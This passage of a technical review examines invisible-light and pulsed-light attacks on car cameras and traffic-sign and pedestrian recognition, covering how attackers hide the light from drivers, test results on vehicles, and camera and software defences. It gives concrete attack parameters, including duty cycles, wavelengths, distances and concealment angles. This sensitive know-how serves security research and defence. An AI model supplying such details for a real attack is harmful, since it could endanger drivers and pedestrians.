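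This is why some infrared lamps have a faint red glow. For covert uses, wavelengths of 940 nanometres or more are preferred over 850 because the eye is much less sensitive to them, according to *Near-infrared power LED for emerging security and defence applications* (Heerlein, Behringer and Jäger, 2011). The camera's signal is also weaker at these wavelengths, since silicon sensors respond best at around 850 nanometres, but the camera loses much less sensitivity than the eye does. In the infrared pixel design described earlier, efficiency falls only from 70% at 850 nanometres to 50% at 940.

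An infrared lamp's glow is easiest to see when the lamp faces the observer, because all the light comes from a tiny, bright chip. A sign spreads the lamp's light over a large area, so the lit patch looks far dimmer. At night, a driver might therefore notice dull red points in a lamp aimed at the car but would be very unlikely to see an infrared spot on a sign. The spinning display also faces the driver, but its motion spreads each LED's glow around a circle and makes it fainter. A source with a faint glow may still be unsafe to look at, because the eye receives its full power.

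### When eye movements reveal fast flicker

Guo and colleagues put the limit of visible flicker at 50 to 90 flashes a second. A lamp that flashes faster than this looks steady as long as its image stays in one place on the retina.

When a person shifts their gaze, their eyes make a quick jump called a saccade, and successive flashes from a flickering light land on different parts of the retina. The person may then see a row of separate lights, called a phantom array. Hibbard, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *A Cerebral Basis for Visual Discomfort and Visual Stress*, note that many car lights flicker 200 times a second, which can make the effect annoyingly visible at night.

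People can also see phantom arrays at much higher frequencies. In *Perisaccadic perception of flashing stimulus*, Stanikunas, Bliumas and colleagues (2026) asked 19 people in a darkened room to move their eyes 40 degrees across a flashing red LED. Sixteen could count separate dashes at 1000 flashes a second, ten at 1600, and only one at 3500.

The eye movements took about 149 milliseconds on average. In that time, a light flashing 1000 times a second leaves about 149 images on the retina, roughly a quarter of a degree apart, or half the width of the full moon. Across all frequencies, the observers reported about 10 dashes on average, although about 104 had crossed the retina.

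These conditions made the flicker unusually easy to see. The LED was about 2000 times as bright as its background, and the observers knew what to look for and could repeat the eye movement up to 15 times. A driver glancing past a roadside lamp has none of these advantages. *Saccadic eye movement speed is related to variations in phantom array effect* reports that people also differ widely in how easily they see the effect, and that visibility depends on other factors such as the brightness and width of the light source.

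In an attack on a sign, the sign's width makes the flicker harder to notice. A sign 75 centimetres wide and 30 metres away spans about 1.4 degrees, so images of it a quarter of a degree apart would mostly overlap. The small lamp beside the sign is more likely to appear as separate points, but an observer who sees them can tell only that the lamp flickers, as many ordinary car lights do.

### A pulse that dazzles the camera but not the eye

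An attacker could also try to hide a visible source by making its flashes extremely short. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University tested this idea in *Invisible CMOS Camera Dazzling for Conducting Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*. They aimed a pulsed red laser directly into a camera, as Köhler and colleagues and Yan and colleagues had done, but considered those earlier attacks still visible to people. They write the eye's averaging of rapid pulses as

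*I*_eye = *D* × *I*_source

where *D* is the duty cycle. A laser with a brightness of 10,000 units during each pulse (*I*_source) and a duty cycle of 0.5% therefore looks like a steady light of 50 units (*I*_eye).

The formula overstates the attacker's advantage because each row of the camera also averages the light, though over a shorter time than the eye does. In the study, each pulse brightened about 37 rows, so if the camera took 30 microseconds to read each row, the exposure lasted about 1.1 milliseconds. The laser fired four pulses per picture at 30 pictures a second, or one pulse every 8.3 milliseconds on average. A row that caught one pulse therefore averaged it over 1.1 milliseconds, while the eye in effect averaged it over 8.3. The light was about 7.5 times as strong for that row as for the eye, even though the duty cycle was only 0.012%.

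Much of the remaining concealment comes from the viewing angle. The Ben-Gurion researchers calculated that a duty cycle of 0.5% would hide the source from anyone more than 10 degrees off the camera's axis, whatever the background brightness. They counted a source as invisible until it looked twice as bright as its background (a contrast threshold of 1).

The calculation may be too optimistic. It relies on a standard formula for disability glare, the haze that a bright light casts over the rest of a person's view when it scatters inside the eye. The formula uses the angle between the light and the direction the person is looking, but the Ben-Gurion researchers use the angle between the person's position and the camera's axis. Someone standing 10 degrees off the axis could turn to face the laser and might then see it clearly. The study does not report a test with human observers.

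The driver of the target car would also be close to the axis. If the driver's head is 40 centimetres to one side of the camera, the angle is less than 5 degrees for any laser more than about 4.6 metres away. A beam narrow enough to hit the camera and miss the driver's face could avoid this problem, but it would be harder to keep aimed at a moving car.

To test the effect on recognition, the researchers placed the laser next to a coffee mug and photographed the mug with a laptop camera in a dark room. They gave the pictures to a version of ResNet50 trained to classify everyday objects. At a duty cycle of 0.012%, the attack succeeded in 85% of 254 trials. The researchers calculated that an observer more than about 5 degrees off the axis would not see the laser. Longer pulses raised the duty cycle to 0.84% and the success rate to about 98%, but widened the zone of visibility to about 15 degrees.

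The researchers chose a dark room because a faint light is hardest to hide there. But darkness also removes the competing light that would weaken the stripes, so the success rates could be lower by day. The mug used in the simulations filled about 40% or 85% of the picture, far more than a traffic sign usually does. The experiments show that very short pulses can mislead a classifier, but they did not involve a car, an automotive camera or a traffic sign.

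### Why the car reports no fault

A check for a broken camera may miss a light attack, because the altered picture still arrives on time, has the right number of pixels, and contains only values that the sensor can normally produce. The picture is also an accurate record of the light that reached the sensor. Encrypting the connection between the camera and the computer would not help, because the interference happens before the sensor produces any data.

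The recognition model doesn't normally report a fault because its job is to choose among the labels it knows. Many classifiers turn their raw scores into percentages with the softmax function,

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ)

where *z*ᵢ is the raw score for label *i* and the sum covers all the labels. Suppose the light changes the raw scores of a stop sign to 5 for "priority road", 2 for "stop" and 1 for "yield". The classifier then reports "priority road" with a confidence of 94%. This figure measures how far one label is ahead of the others. It does not measure whether the picture is trustworthy, and a classifier can be just as confident about an altered sign as about a real one.

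A car can more easily detect cruder attacks, such as those that blind every forward camera or make the label change from frame to frame. Its software is less likely to flag a wrong label that stays consistent, unless it includes a detector designed for such attacks.

### What the driver can notice

An attack with invisible light leaves the sign readable to people, which is a disadvantage for the attacker. A sticker can make a sign harder for both the driver and the camera to read, but an infrared spot affects only the camera. Sato and colleagues point out that drivers of partly automated cars, such as Teslas, must stay alert and be ready to take over. A driver who is watching the road can see a stop sign and notice that the car is not slowing down. Passengers in a driverless car might also notice, but they have no brake pedal to stop the car.

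Even an attentive driver may have little time to react. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour has to start braking about 39 metres before the stop line if it brakes gently, at 2.5 metres per second squared, but only about 12 metres before it if it brakes hard. If the car fails to brake at 39 metres, the driver has about 27 metres, or 1.9 seconds, to notice the mistake and press the brake pedal.

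If the attack makes the car brake for no reason, the driver will notice the braking at once but may not suspect an attack, since a software error could also cause it. Sato and colleagues expect people to find it hard to tell their attack from an ordinary malfunction. A driver can also easily dismiss a wrong speed limit on the dashboard as a misread sign.

### Evidence after the attack

Light leaves no mark on a sign, unlike a sticker, so an inspector will find an ordinary sign once the attacker switches off the laser. It may be easier to find the attacker's equipment, such as the mounting of the spinning display that Kühr and colleagues built, or the sensor that the more precise version of GhostStripe leaves in the target car.

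Recorded video is probably the best evidence of an attack, if the car keeps it. The coloured spot or stripes that misled the software will also appear in the recording, although an investigator could mistake them for lens flare or a faulty camera. A log that contains only the final labels would show that the software classified a sign as "priority road" but not why.

A second camera is most useful if it differs from the first. Two cameras without infrared-cut filters would both record an infrared spot on a sign, so comparing their recordings would not reveal that the spot was infrared. A dashcam with a filter would record a clean sign, and the difference between the recordings would point to infrared light. For flickering light, it helps if the cameras have different shutters. A global shutter records no stripes, and a rolling shutter with a different readout time records stripes of a different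 height. A passer-by who films the sign with a phone could therefore capture evidence of an attack that nobody at the scene can see.

If the attacker aims the light into one lens, even an identical second camera can help, because the beam may miss it. If the car saves both pictures, an object that disappears from one but remains in the other would be a strong sign of interference.

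## What the attacks need, and what they have shown on real vehicles

In the published tests of the seven attacks, no production car is reported to have braked, accelerated or steered wrongly because of the light. Two attacks changed what a driver-assistance product displayed. The other five fooled recognition software that the researchers ran on pictures from their own cameras.

The table compares the conditions of the tests that used real light. The distance is from the camera to the sign, or to the light source if the light shone straight into the lens.

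| Attack | Light | What it lights | Camera property | Timing needed | Surrounding light | Greatest distance | Top speed | Highest level tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared lamps | near-infrared | lens | no infrared-cut filter | none | mainly night or indoors | about 10 m | 8 km/h | driver-assistance product (display only) |
| Infrared laser spot | near-infrared | sign | no infrared-cut filter | none | up to 982 lux | 12 m | 13 km/h | camera in a moving car |
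| Infrared through film | near-infrared | sign | no infrared-cut filter | none | about 1000 lux | 30 m | 30 km/h | camera in a moving car |
| Spinning display | near-infrared | lens | no infrared-cut filter, long exposure | one full turn per exposure | indoors or night | 30 m | 10 km/h | camera in a moving car |
| Flickering LED | visible | sign | rolling shutter, short exposure | frame rate; also frame start for a chosen label | cloudy day; 15,000 lux on a model road | 32 m | 30 km/h | camera in a moving car |
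| Pulsed laser | visible | lens | rolling shutter | frame rate, to hold a stripe still | outdoors | 80 m | 20 km/h | camera in a moving car; vehicle control only in a simulator |
| Pulsed torch | visible | lens | HDR fusion | chosen flash rate | mostly dark or dim | 8 m | parked | driver-assistance product (display only) |

The spinning display needs a long exposure and the flickering LED needs a short one, so a single camera setting is unlikely to be vulnerable to both. The same camera could still be vulnerable to the LED by day and to the display at night.

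Attacks that light a sign don't require the attacker to keep a lamp aimed at a moving car. For attacks aimed at the car, Wang and colleagues estimate that an attacker 5 to 15 metres from a Tesla travelling at 64 km/h would have to turn the lamp by 0.5 to 1.8 degrees a second. That may be realistic for someone driving ahead of the target, but not for someone at the roadside. A roadside lamp 3 metres from the car's path would have to turn by about 1.2 degrees a second when the car is 50 metres away, and by about 28 degrees a second when it is 10 metres away.

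### From a misread frame to a wrong manoeuvre

After misreading a frame, the software usually combines readings from many frames, may compare the result with a map or other sensors, and then decides whether the car should respond. Any of these steps can stop the error from causing a wrong manoeuvre, but the software can also make a brief error persist.

Ordinary tracking software keeps a detection for a few seconds at most, but some production cars keep a sign in memory for much longer. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* tested this by showing a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hiding it for 20 to 60 seconds, and then driving the car past the spot where the sign had been. Three of the four car models kept the sign in memory in every run.

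Suppose a car records 100 frames of a sign, and an attack has a 90% chance of spoiling each frame, independently of the others. The chance that the attack succeeds on a given drive depends on how the software combines the frames.

| Rule in the software | What the attack has to achieve | Chance per drive |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a false sign after one frame | show the false sign at least once | almost 100% |
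| Follow the majority of frames | spoil more than half | almost 100% |
| Accept the real sign after three correct frames in a row | prevent any such run of three | 92% |
| Accept the real sign after one correct frame | spoil all 100 | 0.003% |

Real errors are not independent, which can completely change the attack's chance of success. If the ten or so correct frames come one after another, the car gets the three in a row it needs, and the attack's chance under the third rule falls from 92% to zero. If the attack spoils every frame in nine drives out of ten and none in the tenth, it succeeds in 90% of drives under all four rules. The simpler version of GhostStripe, the flickering-LED attack, behaved partly like this.

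*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* makes a similar calculation, but counts short stretches of the approach instead of single frames. If a car can recognise a sign from distance *d*, travels at speed *v* and needs time *t* to register the sign, the number of chances it gets is

*m* = *d* / (*v* × *t*)

If the attack succeeds in each stretch with probability *x*, its chances over the whole approach are

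hiding a real sign: *x*^*m*

showing a false sign: 1 − (1 − *x*)^*m*

If a sign is recognisable from 30 metres and a car needs one second to register it, a car travelling at 10 km/h has 10.8 one-second chances to do so. An attack with a 90% success rate per chance hides the sign for the whole approach on about 32% of drives. At 50 km/h the car has only 2.2 chances, and the attack hides the sign on about 80% of drives. Driving tests at low speed may therefore underestimate a hiding attack, provided that motion blur and aiming errors don't reduce its success rate per chance at higher speeds. One second was the shortest display time the researchers tried, so if the cars can register a sign faster, hiding one is harder than this example suggests.

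Success usually varies with distance, so the full formula uses a separate rate for each part of the approach. One printed attack hid a stop sign in 57% of frames on average, but in only 10% between 5 and 10 metres, and its estimated success over a whole approach was 6.6%. Another hid the sign in 87% of frames on average, and its estimated success over an approach was 45%. A version of the second attack that created false stop signs had only about a third of the hiding version's per-frame success rate, but its estimated success over an approach was 88%.

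Most of the invisible light attacks on signs replace one label with another. The researchers discuss this kind of attack but did not test it on the cars. They say the outcome depends on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one. If the first reading stays in memory, the attack has to work from far away. If later readings replace it, the last reading before the car passes a speed limit sign is the one that matters.

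The spinning display often failed at 5 metres, so it seems better suited for use against cars that keep their first reading. The more precise version of GhostStripe seems better against cars that keep updating their reading, because it worked better as the car got closer.

### Maps, other sensors and the decision to act

A map can supply a stop sign that the camera missed, or contradict a false speed limit. Zimmer and colleagues assume that the car relies on cameras alone. They argue that map data is often missing or out of date, and that a car would probably brake if it read 20 km/h where the map listed 80. They did not test whether a car would brake, and it could equally be programmed to trust the map.

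It is unclear how many cars make such a comparison. The researchers who tested the four commercial models checked the websites and manuals of 13 brands that offer sign recognition. For 12 of them, they found no evidence that the system uses anything but the camera, though a manual may leave out such details.

Radar or lidar can expose a false pedestrian but not a false sign reading, so false objects are easier for a car to reject.

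Even if the software accepts a wrong sign, the car may only display it, and the driver would have to believe the display before making a wrong manoeuvre. In the three commercial models that recognised speed limits, the new limit appeared only when the car was halfway past the sign, too late for the driver to compare it easily with the sign itself. A car that adjusts its own speed can respond without the driver's agreement, but its planning software may still limit how sharply it does so.

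The pulsed-laser studies followed errors all the way to braking and collisions, but only in simulators.

### Sign attacks on commercial cars

Researchers have tested commercial cars more thoroughly with printed signs than with invisible light. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's recognition system in real driving. The researchers designed the signs without access to the system's internals.

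*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* covers more cars. The researchers tested four of these five models, all from model year 2023 or 2024: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. They do not say which four they tested or which result belongs to which car.

Researchers put printed stickers on stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs, using three published methods meant to hide a sign. They designed stickers with each method on each of two research networks, which gave six attacks per type of sign. They drove towards the signs at 8 km/h on the roof of a car park, three times for each attack. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

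| Car | Remembers signs | Attacks that hid the stop sign | Attacks that hid the speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | no | 0 of 6 | not supported |
| C2 | yes | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| C3 | yes | not supported | 0 of 6 |
| C4 | yes | not supported | 0 of 6 |

The researchers suggest that sign memory may be a major reason so few attacks worked, but the results for individual cars do not fit this explanation well. C1 did not remember stop signs, yet it resisted all six attacks on them. C2 did remember them and was the only car that any attack fooled. At least part of the resistance must have another cause. Perhaps the cars' networks differ from the research networks.

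Earlier results on research networks also poorly predicted what happened on the cars. One of the two successful attacks used a method that had transferred to other networks in only 18.9% of cases, but it hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs. Another method, which had transferred in 89.8% of cases and fooled an unnamed commercial car in its original study, fooled none of these four cars.

Three runs are too few to rule out an occasional success. An attack that works a third of the time would fail three times in a row in about 30% of tests. The researchers also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts all sales of five brands, but they tested only one model from each of four brands. A brand's other models may use different cameras or software.

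None of these tests of altered signs on commercial cars used invisible light. They took place in sunshine, at 25,000 to 30,000 lux, which is far brighter than in the physical tests of infrared attacks on signs. The stickers were also designed against research networks and then had to work on the cars' own systems, whereas most of the invisible light attacks were designed using scores from the network they targeted. The failures on commercial cars therefore do not show that a light pattern designed for a particular car would fail.

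### Which production cameras lack the filter

The best evidence concerns the Tesla Model 3. Its display showed a red light in response to near-infrared lamps, and Wang and colleagues also published a picture from a side camera blinded with infrared. These results show that the cameras recorded the light, but do not quite prove that they had no filter, because light from a strong lamp at close range can leak through an imperfect one. The results also come from a single 2021 study, and a manufacturer can change its cameras between model years.

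The MobilEye camera that Petit and colleagues blinded in 2015 must also have recorded near-infrared. The lamp was only 50 centimetres away, so a leaking filter is a more plausible explanation in that case. The test provides little information about the company's current cameras.

The unnamed car that Sato and colleagues examined adds little, because nobody can check the result without knowing the model.

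Broader claims have weaker evidence. Zimmer and colleagues write that infrared filters are often missing from most modern vehicles, and they name Mobileye and Mercedes as companies that choose infrared-sensitive cameras. They cite a review of vehicle sensors, the 2021 Tesla tests and patents, but no measurements of production cameras. A patent shows that a company considered a design, but the company may not sell it. They also mention the STURDeCAM88, a recent e-con Systems camera module without a filter, but do not identify a production car that uses it.

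Kühr and colleagues point out that some driver-assistance systems already use infrared-sensitive cameras to see better at night. But those cameras may not be the ones that read traffic signs, so their use does not show that sign recognition in those cars is vulnerable.

The infrared sign experiments used separate camera modules, not the built-in cameras of production cars, so they do not settle the question either. Filming the same infrared lamp with the built-in cameras of many cars would give a much better answer but require access to the unprocessed images.

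### Disclosures and attacks on public roads

Zimmer and colleagues told Mercedes, Mobileye, Tesla, Sony and OnSemi about their findings and their proposed method for detecting the attack. Sony and OnSemi make image sensors of the kind used in the tests. The paper does not mention a reply from any of the five companies. The researchers used only public datasets and research networks, so a company would have to test its own products to find out whether they are affected.

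The researchers who tested printed stickers notified the manufacturers of all four cars. They write that they kept the models anonymous as part of an agreement with the companies, so at least some of the companies must have responded. They do not say whether any manufacturer changed its software. Wang and colleagues do not mention contacting Tesla about the infrared lamps.

None of these papers describes anyone using invisible light to attack traffic on a public road. This is only weak evidence that such an attack has never happened, because the papers report experiments and do not survey road incidents, and an attack could be mistaken for a software fault.

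## Defences in the camera

A manufacturer can stop some of these attacks in the camera, before the image reaches the recognition software. Such a defence works with any recognition network, but it usually has to be part of the original design, and each one protects against only some kinds of light.

### Infrared-cut filters

Kühr and colleagues filmed their spinning display with the same model of Sony sensor, with and without an infrared-cut filter. Their two main networks misread every picture taken without the filter. The filter blocked the display's light, and both networks then read every picture correctly, with an average confidence of about 93%. The result was the same for the full disc and the pair of wedges.

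Only the filter changed, so it almost certainly made the difference. But the test covered a single sensor and LEDs at 860 nanometres, well inside the band that these filters block. Filters have different cut-off wavelengths, and one that starts blocking at a longer wavelength would let through more light from the 780-nanometre laser that Sato and colleagues used. Even so, if a filter passes 1% of the infrared, an attacker would need 100 times as much power to produce the same spot. A laser with that much more power would be far more dangerous to passers-by.

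The main drawback of an infrared filter is poorer night vision. The filtered pictures looked darker because they lacked the infrared reflections from the scene. An unlit pedestrian is a much more common danger than an attacker with an infrared lamp, so a manufacturer could reasonably decide to leave the filter out. Zimmer and colleagues give lane markings and cost as further possible reasons. They also considered covering signs with a film that absorbs infrared, but the film impairs normal sign recognition. Kühr and colleagues acknowledge that adding filters to cars already on the road may not be feasible.

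The filter does nothing against the flickering LED, the pulsed lasers or the pulsed torch, which all use visible light.

### Switchable filters and separate infrared pixels

Many security cameras have an infrared-blocking filter that covers the sensor by day and moves aside at night. In a car, this would protect the camera at the wrong time, because infrared attacks work best in the dark and fade in bright daylight. The car could instead move the filter into place briefly whenever it reads a sign, and check whether the reading changes. If this took half a second, a car at 50 km/h would travel about 7 metres.

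Another option is a sensor with extra pixels that record only infrared, the type for which Park and Kang developed their colour correction. The processor can then subtract the infrared from each colour. If a white part of a sign gives 150 in every colour and a laser spot adds 60, the colour pixels record 210 and the infrared pixels record 60. Subtraction restores the original 150.

Subtracting the infrared from the colour values fails when the spot is too bright. If the infrared adds 200 and the colour pixels reach their maximum of 255, subtracting 200 leaves 55, so the bright spot turns dark. The spinning display drove all three colours to their maximum over part of the picture, so subtraction would probably have failed there. A laser near 780 nanometres causes another error, because the red, green and blue filters still pass different amounts of light at that wavelength.

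Even when subtraction fails, the software could use the extra pixels to identify the spot as infrared and treat the sign as suspect. However, the extra pixels would leave fewer for colour. Kühr and colleagues tested only a fixed filter, so their result does not show how well either alternative would work.

### Global shutters

A global shutter prevents a flickering lamp or pulsed laser from producing stripes in the image. Köhler and colleagues point out that the light still enters the camera, so an attacker can blind it.

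Suppose a laser fires 750 pulses a second, each 10 microseconds long, at a camera that takes 30 pictures a second with an exposure of 200 microseconds. A rolling shutter can record up to 25 stripes in each picture. A global shutter would catch a pulse in only about 16% of pictures, assuming random timing, and those pictures would become brighter all over. Software can detect this sudden brightening more easily than stripes.

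A global shutter would record the light from GhostStripe's flickering LED as an even tint on the sign. An even infrared tint did not fool the classifier that Zimmer and colleagues tested, which suggests that the LED's tint would usually be harmless, though strongly coloured light could have a different effect. A global shutter does not protect against infrared spots. The pulsed torch also remains a threat, because a camera with a global shutter may still merge exposures taken one after another.

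A global shutter sensor needs extra memory to hold every pixel's signal until readout, which makes the chip larger and more expensive. Replacing the cameras in existing systems would cost much more. Guo and colleagues recommend global shutters against GhostStripe but did not test one.

### Random row order and timing

A defence that might be cheaper is to keep the rolling shutter but read its rows in random order, as both Guo and colleagues and Yan and colleagues suggest. In the earlier example, the traffic light covers 37 of the picture's 964 rows and the laser stripe is 56 rows tall. In random order, the same pulse would brighten 56 rows scattered across the picture. On average, only about two of them would cross the traffic light, probably too few to change its apparent colour.

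However, random order could help an attacker who only wants to hide objects. The attack by Köhler and colleagues worked best with many narrow stripes, and random order splits every wide stripe into the narrowest ones possible. Software could repair isolated rows using their neighbours, but only if most of the neighbours were clean.

Reading the rows in random order would also make moving objects look worse. A car that crosses the picture at 300 pixels a second moves 9 pixels in the 30 milliseconds that a sensor might take to read all its rows. This movement would give the car ragged edges, instead of the slight lean it has when the rows are read in the normal order.

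Domeke suggests shifting the start of each picture or set of exposures by a small random amount, but did not test this. If a camera reads a row every 30 microseconds, a shift of up to 1 millisecond moves the stripes by up to 33 rows, about a third of the height of a sign 30 metres away. The simpler version of GhostStripe relies on a constant frame rate, so its stripes would move between frames and the label would probably change more often. The version with a sensor on the camera's power cable detects when each frame starts, so it might be able to adjust to the shifts.

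Random timing would probably help less against the pulsed torch, because a pulse is likely to land in the longest exposure no matter when the sequence starts. Varying exposure lengths would not help much against GhostStripe unless some exposures were long, because the attack worked across a wide range of short exposures.

### Longer exposures

Some driving cameras already use exposures of about 11 milliseconds to catch pulsed traffic lights. Mobileye engineer Gabriel Bowers explains in an interview with AutoSens, a vehicle-sensor conference organiser, that an exposure this long averages the light over one full cycle of the slowest flicker expected on the road, about 90 flashes a second.

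The same averaging almost erases GhostStripe's stripes. If a lamp's brightness rises and falls smoothly about 1000 times a second, an 11-millisecond exposure leaves at most about 3% of the contrast between bright and dark rows. An attacker could keep about 22% of the contrast by slowing the lamp to 130 cycles a second, and most people would still see its light as steady. But each cycle would cover about 256 rows, so the sign would show a soft gradient instead of a detailed pattern.

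GhostStripe's targeted attack failed at 4 milliseconds, which supports this, although Guo and colleagues found that the attack still caused other misreadings at short distances.

Long exposures are less useful against a laser aimed into the lens. An 11-millisecond exposure prevents the attacker from making the fine stripes that hide objects best, but even a very short pulse then brightens about 370 rows, a large part of the picture.

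A longer exposure also makes it easier for a laser pulse to cover a traffic light in the picture. With one pulse per picture at a random moment, the chance of covering all 37 rows of the traffic light rises from about 2% to about 30%. The attacker would need a stronger laser, though, because each row also collects more ordinary light. The spinning infrared display also works better with long exposures, so a camera that uses long exposures needs an infrared-cut filter more.

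The drawback of a long exposure is motion blur. Bowers calculates that at 120 km/h, an 11-millisecond exposure blurs the image of a street sign by about 3 micrometres on the sensor at a distance of 50 metres, and by about 7 micrometres at 30 metres. The blur more than doubles while the image of the sign grows by only two-thirds, so the sign can become harder to read as the car approaches.

A long exposure can also wash out bright areas, so some newer sensors add a capacitor to each pixel to store the excess charge. This lets a single long exposure keep detail in those areas and should reduce the need to merge exposures taken in sequence, the step that the pulsed torch exploits.

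### Rejecting a spoiled exposure

A camera that merges exposures can check them first. In Domeke's proposed method, software measures the brightness of the short, medium and long exposures and compares each with its normal or recent value. It discards an exposure that differs too much, or gives it almost no weight, and builds the picture from the other two.

Domeke tested this on simulated night scenes, with false light added only to the long exposure. The software found the spoiled exposure in all 756 cases and never rejected an exposure from a clean set. The median error in the picture's brightness fell from 60.46% to 12.60%. The remaining error is probably there because the long exposure holds most of the detail in dark areas, and the other two exposures cannot fully replace it.

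These conditions made detection fairly easy. The test did not include pulses that hit the short or medium exposure, or several exposures at once. The software can discard only one exposure. A pulse too weak to trigger the check would also get through. If the software uses recent pictures as its reference, a torch that keeps flashing might gradually make the spoiled values look normal.

The perfect score on clean sets is little evidence of how the defence would perform in tunnels or facing oncoming headlights, and Domeke accepts that sudden but harmless changes in light could also cause a rejection. The car would then lose some picture quality just when the lighting was difficult.

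The prototype added about 109 milliseconds per picture, more than three times the interval between pictures at 30 frames a second. Its code was not optimised, so a version built into the camera could be much faster. Often only the manufacturer could build it in, because the exposures are merged inside the sensor chip. For the same reason, Domeke could not test the method in commercial cameras.

Domeke also suggests that a camera could light the scene itself to reduce the torch's relative effect. A camera that used an infrared lamp for this could not have an infrared-cut filter, so it would be vulnerable to the infrared attacks.

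### A second camera that differs from the first

Differences between two cameras can warn the car during an attack and help investigators afterwards. The table shows what each kind of difference could reveal.

| Difference in the second camera | What a disagreement could reveal | What both cameras could still get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| has an infrared-cut filter | infrared light on a sign or from a lamp | signs with visible stripes |
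| starts its exposures at a different time | stripes at different heights, or a pulse in only one picture | signs with infrared spots |
| has a different focal length | stripes that fit the sign in only one picture | signs with infrared spots |
| sits elsewhere on the car | a beam aimed into one lens | signs with any projected pattern |

*Systems and Methods for Mitigating Light-Emitting Diode (LED) Imaging Artifacts* (Herman, 2022), a Ford patent, describes two cameras that start their exposures at different times. If one camera records an LED traffic light as off because its exposure fell between pulses, the other may record it as on. A controller compares the two images and classifies the light as on. The design is meant for ordinary flicker, but the offset would also shift stripes between the two images. At 30 microseconds per row, a delay of 5 milliseconds moves a stripe by about 167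 rows.

Köhler and colleagues point out that a disagreement between two cameras does not show which one is right, and argue that extra cameras add a lot of cost for little security. Harmless errors would also cause disagreements. If each camera independently misread 1% of frames, the two would disagree about every 1.7 seconds while a sign was in view, so the software would have to wait to see whether a disagreement lasted.

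The problem is easier if the car is set up in advance to use a particular camera for each task. It could read signs with an infrared-filtered camera and look for pedestrians at night with an unfiltered one. Signs reflect headlights strongly, so the filtered camera should still be able to read them in the dark. This would keep most of the benefit of infrared night vision without letting infrared light affect how the car reads signs.

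A second camera adds little protection if the software rarely uses it. Guo and colleagues note that Baidu's Apollo platform recognises traffic lights mainly with its telephoto camera and keeps the wide-angle one as a backup, so an attacker could concentrate on the telephoto camera.

### Thermal cameras have weaknesses of their own

Some self-driving vehicles also carry thermal cameras, which record the heat that objects give off at wavelengths of about 8 to 14 micrometres. These wavelengths are roughly ten times as long as those of near-infrared light, so the lamps and lasers described above should not affect thermal cameras directly. Thermal cameras can help a car find pedestrians in the dark, but they read signs poorly because differently coloured paints at the same temperature look much the same to them.

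In *The Heat is On* (2026), Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues tested three thermal cameras and found that an ordinary heat lamp could hide a pedestrian or create a false one. People nearby cannot see the lamp's heat radiation.

The lamp hides a pedestrian by upsetting the contrast. A thermal camera has to fit a wide range of heat readings into 256 shades of grey. In one of the cameras, the shade under attack was roughly

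*shade* = 0.83 × 255 × (*I* − *I*_min) / (*I*_max − *I*_min)

where *I* is the reading at one pixel and *I*_min and *I*_max are the lowest and highest readings in the picture. Suppose the readings run from 6000 to 7500 and a pedestrian has a reading of 7400, which gives a shade of about 198. If a lamp raises the highest reading to 16,000, the pedestrian's shade falls to about 30 and the figure almost disappears.

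The researchers tested this from a car driving at 40 km/h towards a pedestrian who stood next to the lamp. All three detection networks missed the pedestrian every time with one camera, and in 43% to 78% of cases with the least affected camera.

The camera recalibrates every few minutes to correct for drift, and this can produce false pedestrians. If a hot object stays in view just before a calibration, the camera corrects for it as if it were drift, which leaves an imprint in later pictures. The researchers used a lamp shaped like a person. While the car then drove 500 metres at 40 km/h, the networks falsely detected a pedestrian in at least 55% of pictures with one camera and at least 92% with another.

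This attack needs a stationary car and a lamp close to it. The lamp was 50 centimetres from two of the cameras and 3 metres from the third, and the exposure needed at night ranged from 5 seconds to a minute. A lamp can also create a false figure by reflecting inside the lens, but in the tests this worked only from 1 to 2 metres away.

Adding a colour camera did not solve the problem. Bhupathiraju and colleagues added the lamp's effect to thermal pictures, left the matching colour pictures unchanged, and fed both to two networks that combine them. The networks' average precision for pedestrians, which had been at least 0.94 out of 1, fell by 0.80 in one and 0.31 in the other.

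Changes to the image processing helped a great deal in the researchers' own tests. When the software ignored extreme heat readings while setting the contrast, one network detected a pedestrian next to the lamp in at least 96% of pictures at every distance from 5 to 20 metres. Pausing the calibration wherever a reading kept rising prevented the imprint.

To remove reflections, the software darkens the point opposite any very hot object in the picture. This worked every time, but it might also dim a real pedestrian opposite a hot exhaust pipe.

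## Defences in the recognition software

Manufacturers can update the software in cars already on the road, but can seldom fit them with a filter or a different sensor. However, recognition software usually receives only the finished picture, in which infrared light looks like ordinary colour. Some software defences search the picture for traces of the attacker's light. Others make the recognition network harder to fool, or compare its output with other information.

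### Four detectors for infrared light

Each of the four infrared studies proposes a detector for its own attack. None of the detectors checks for the stripes that flickering visible light produces.

| Detector | Trace of the attack | Attacks found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | red light with no reflection on the road | no single rate (AUC 0.82) | no single rate |
| Sato and colleagues | grainy coloured spot on a sign | 96% by day, 92% by night | 2.7% by day, 6.7% by night |
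| Zimmer and colleagues | too many separate shapes on a sign | 98% with a stationary camera, 75% from a moving car | none when stationary, 3.4% when moving |
| Kühr and colleagues | magenta fringe around an overexposed area | 55% to 99% of frames | 2 in about 27,000 frames |

The lamp detector identifies infrared lamps by their lack of a reflection in the camera image. When Wang and colleagues lit walls of different colours, the camera recorded reflections of visible magenta light but not of infrared at 850 nanometres. Their software picks out lights that look close to red, searches the road for a reflection of each, and alerts the driver if it finds none.

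The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that the detector ranks a random false light as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. Wang and colleagues consider 0.82 good enough to warn a driver, which seems optimistic. If the scores for real and false lights followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flagged 1% of real lights would catch only about 15% of false ones. The researchers attribute the imperfect score to stray light on the road at night and accept that weather also affects it. A wet road reflects visible light like a mirror, so it might also reflect infrared and make a false light seem real.

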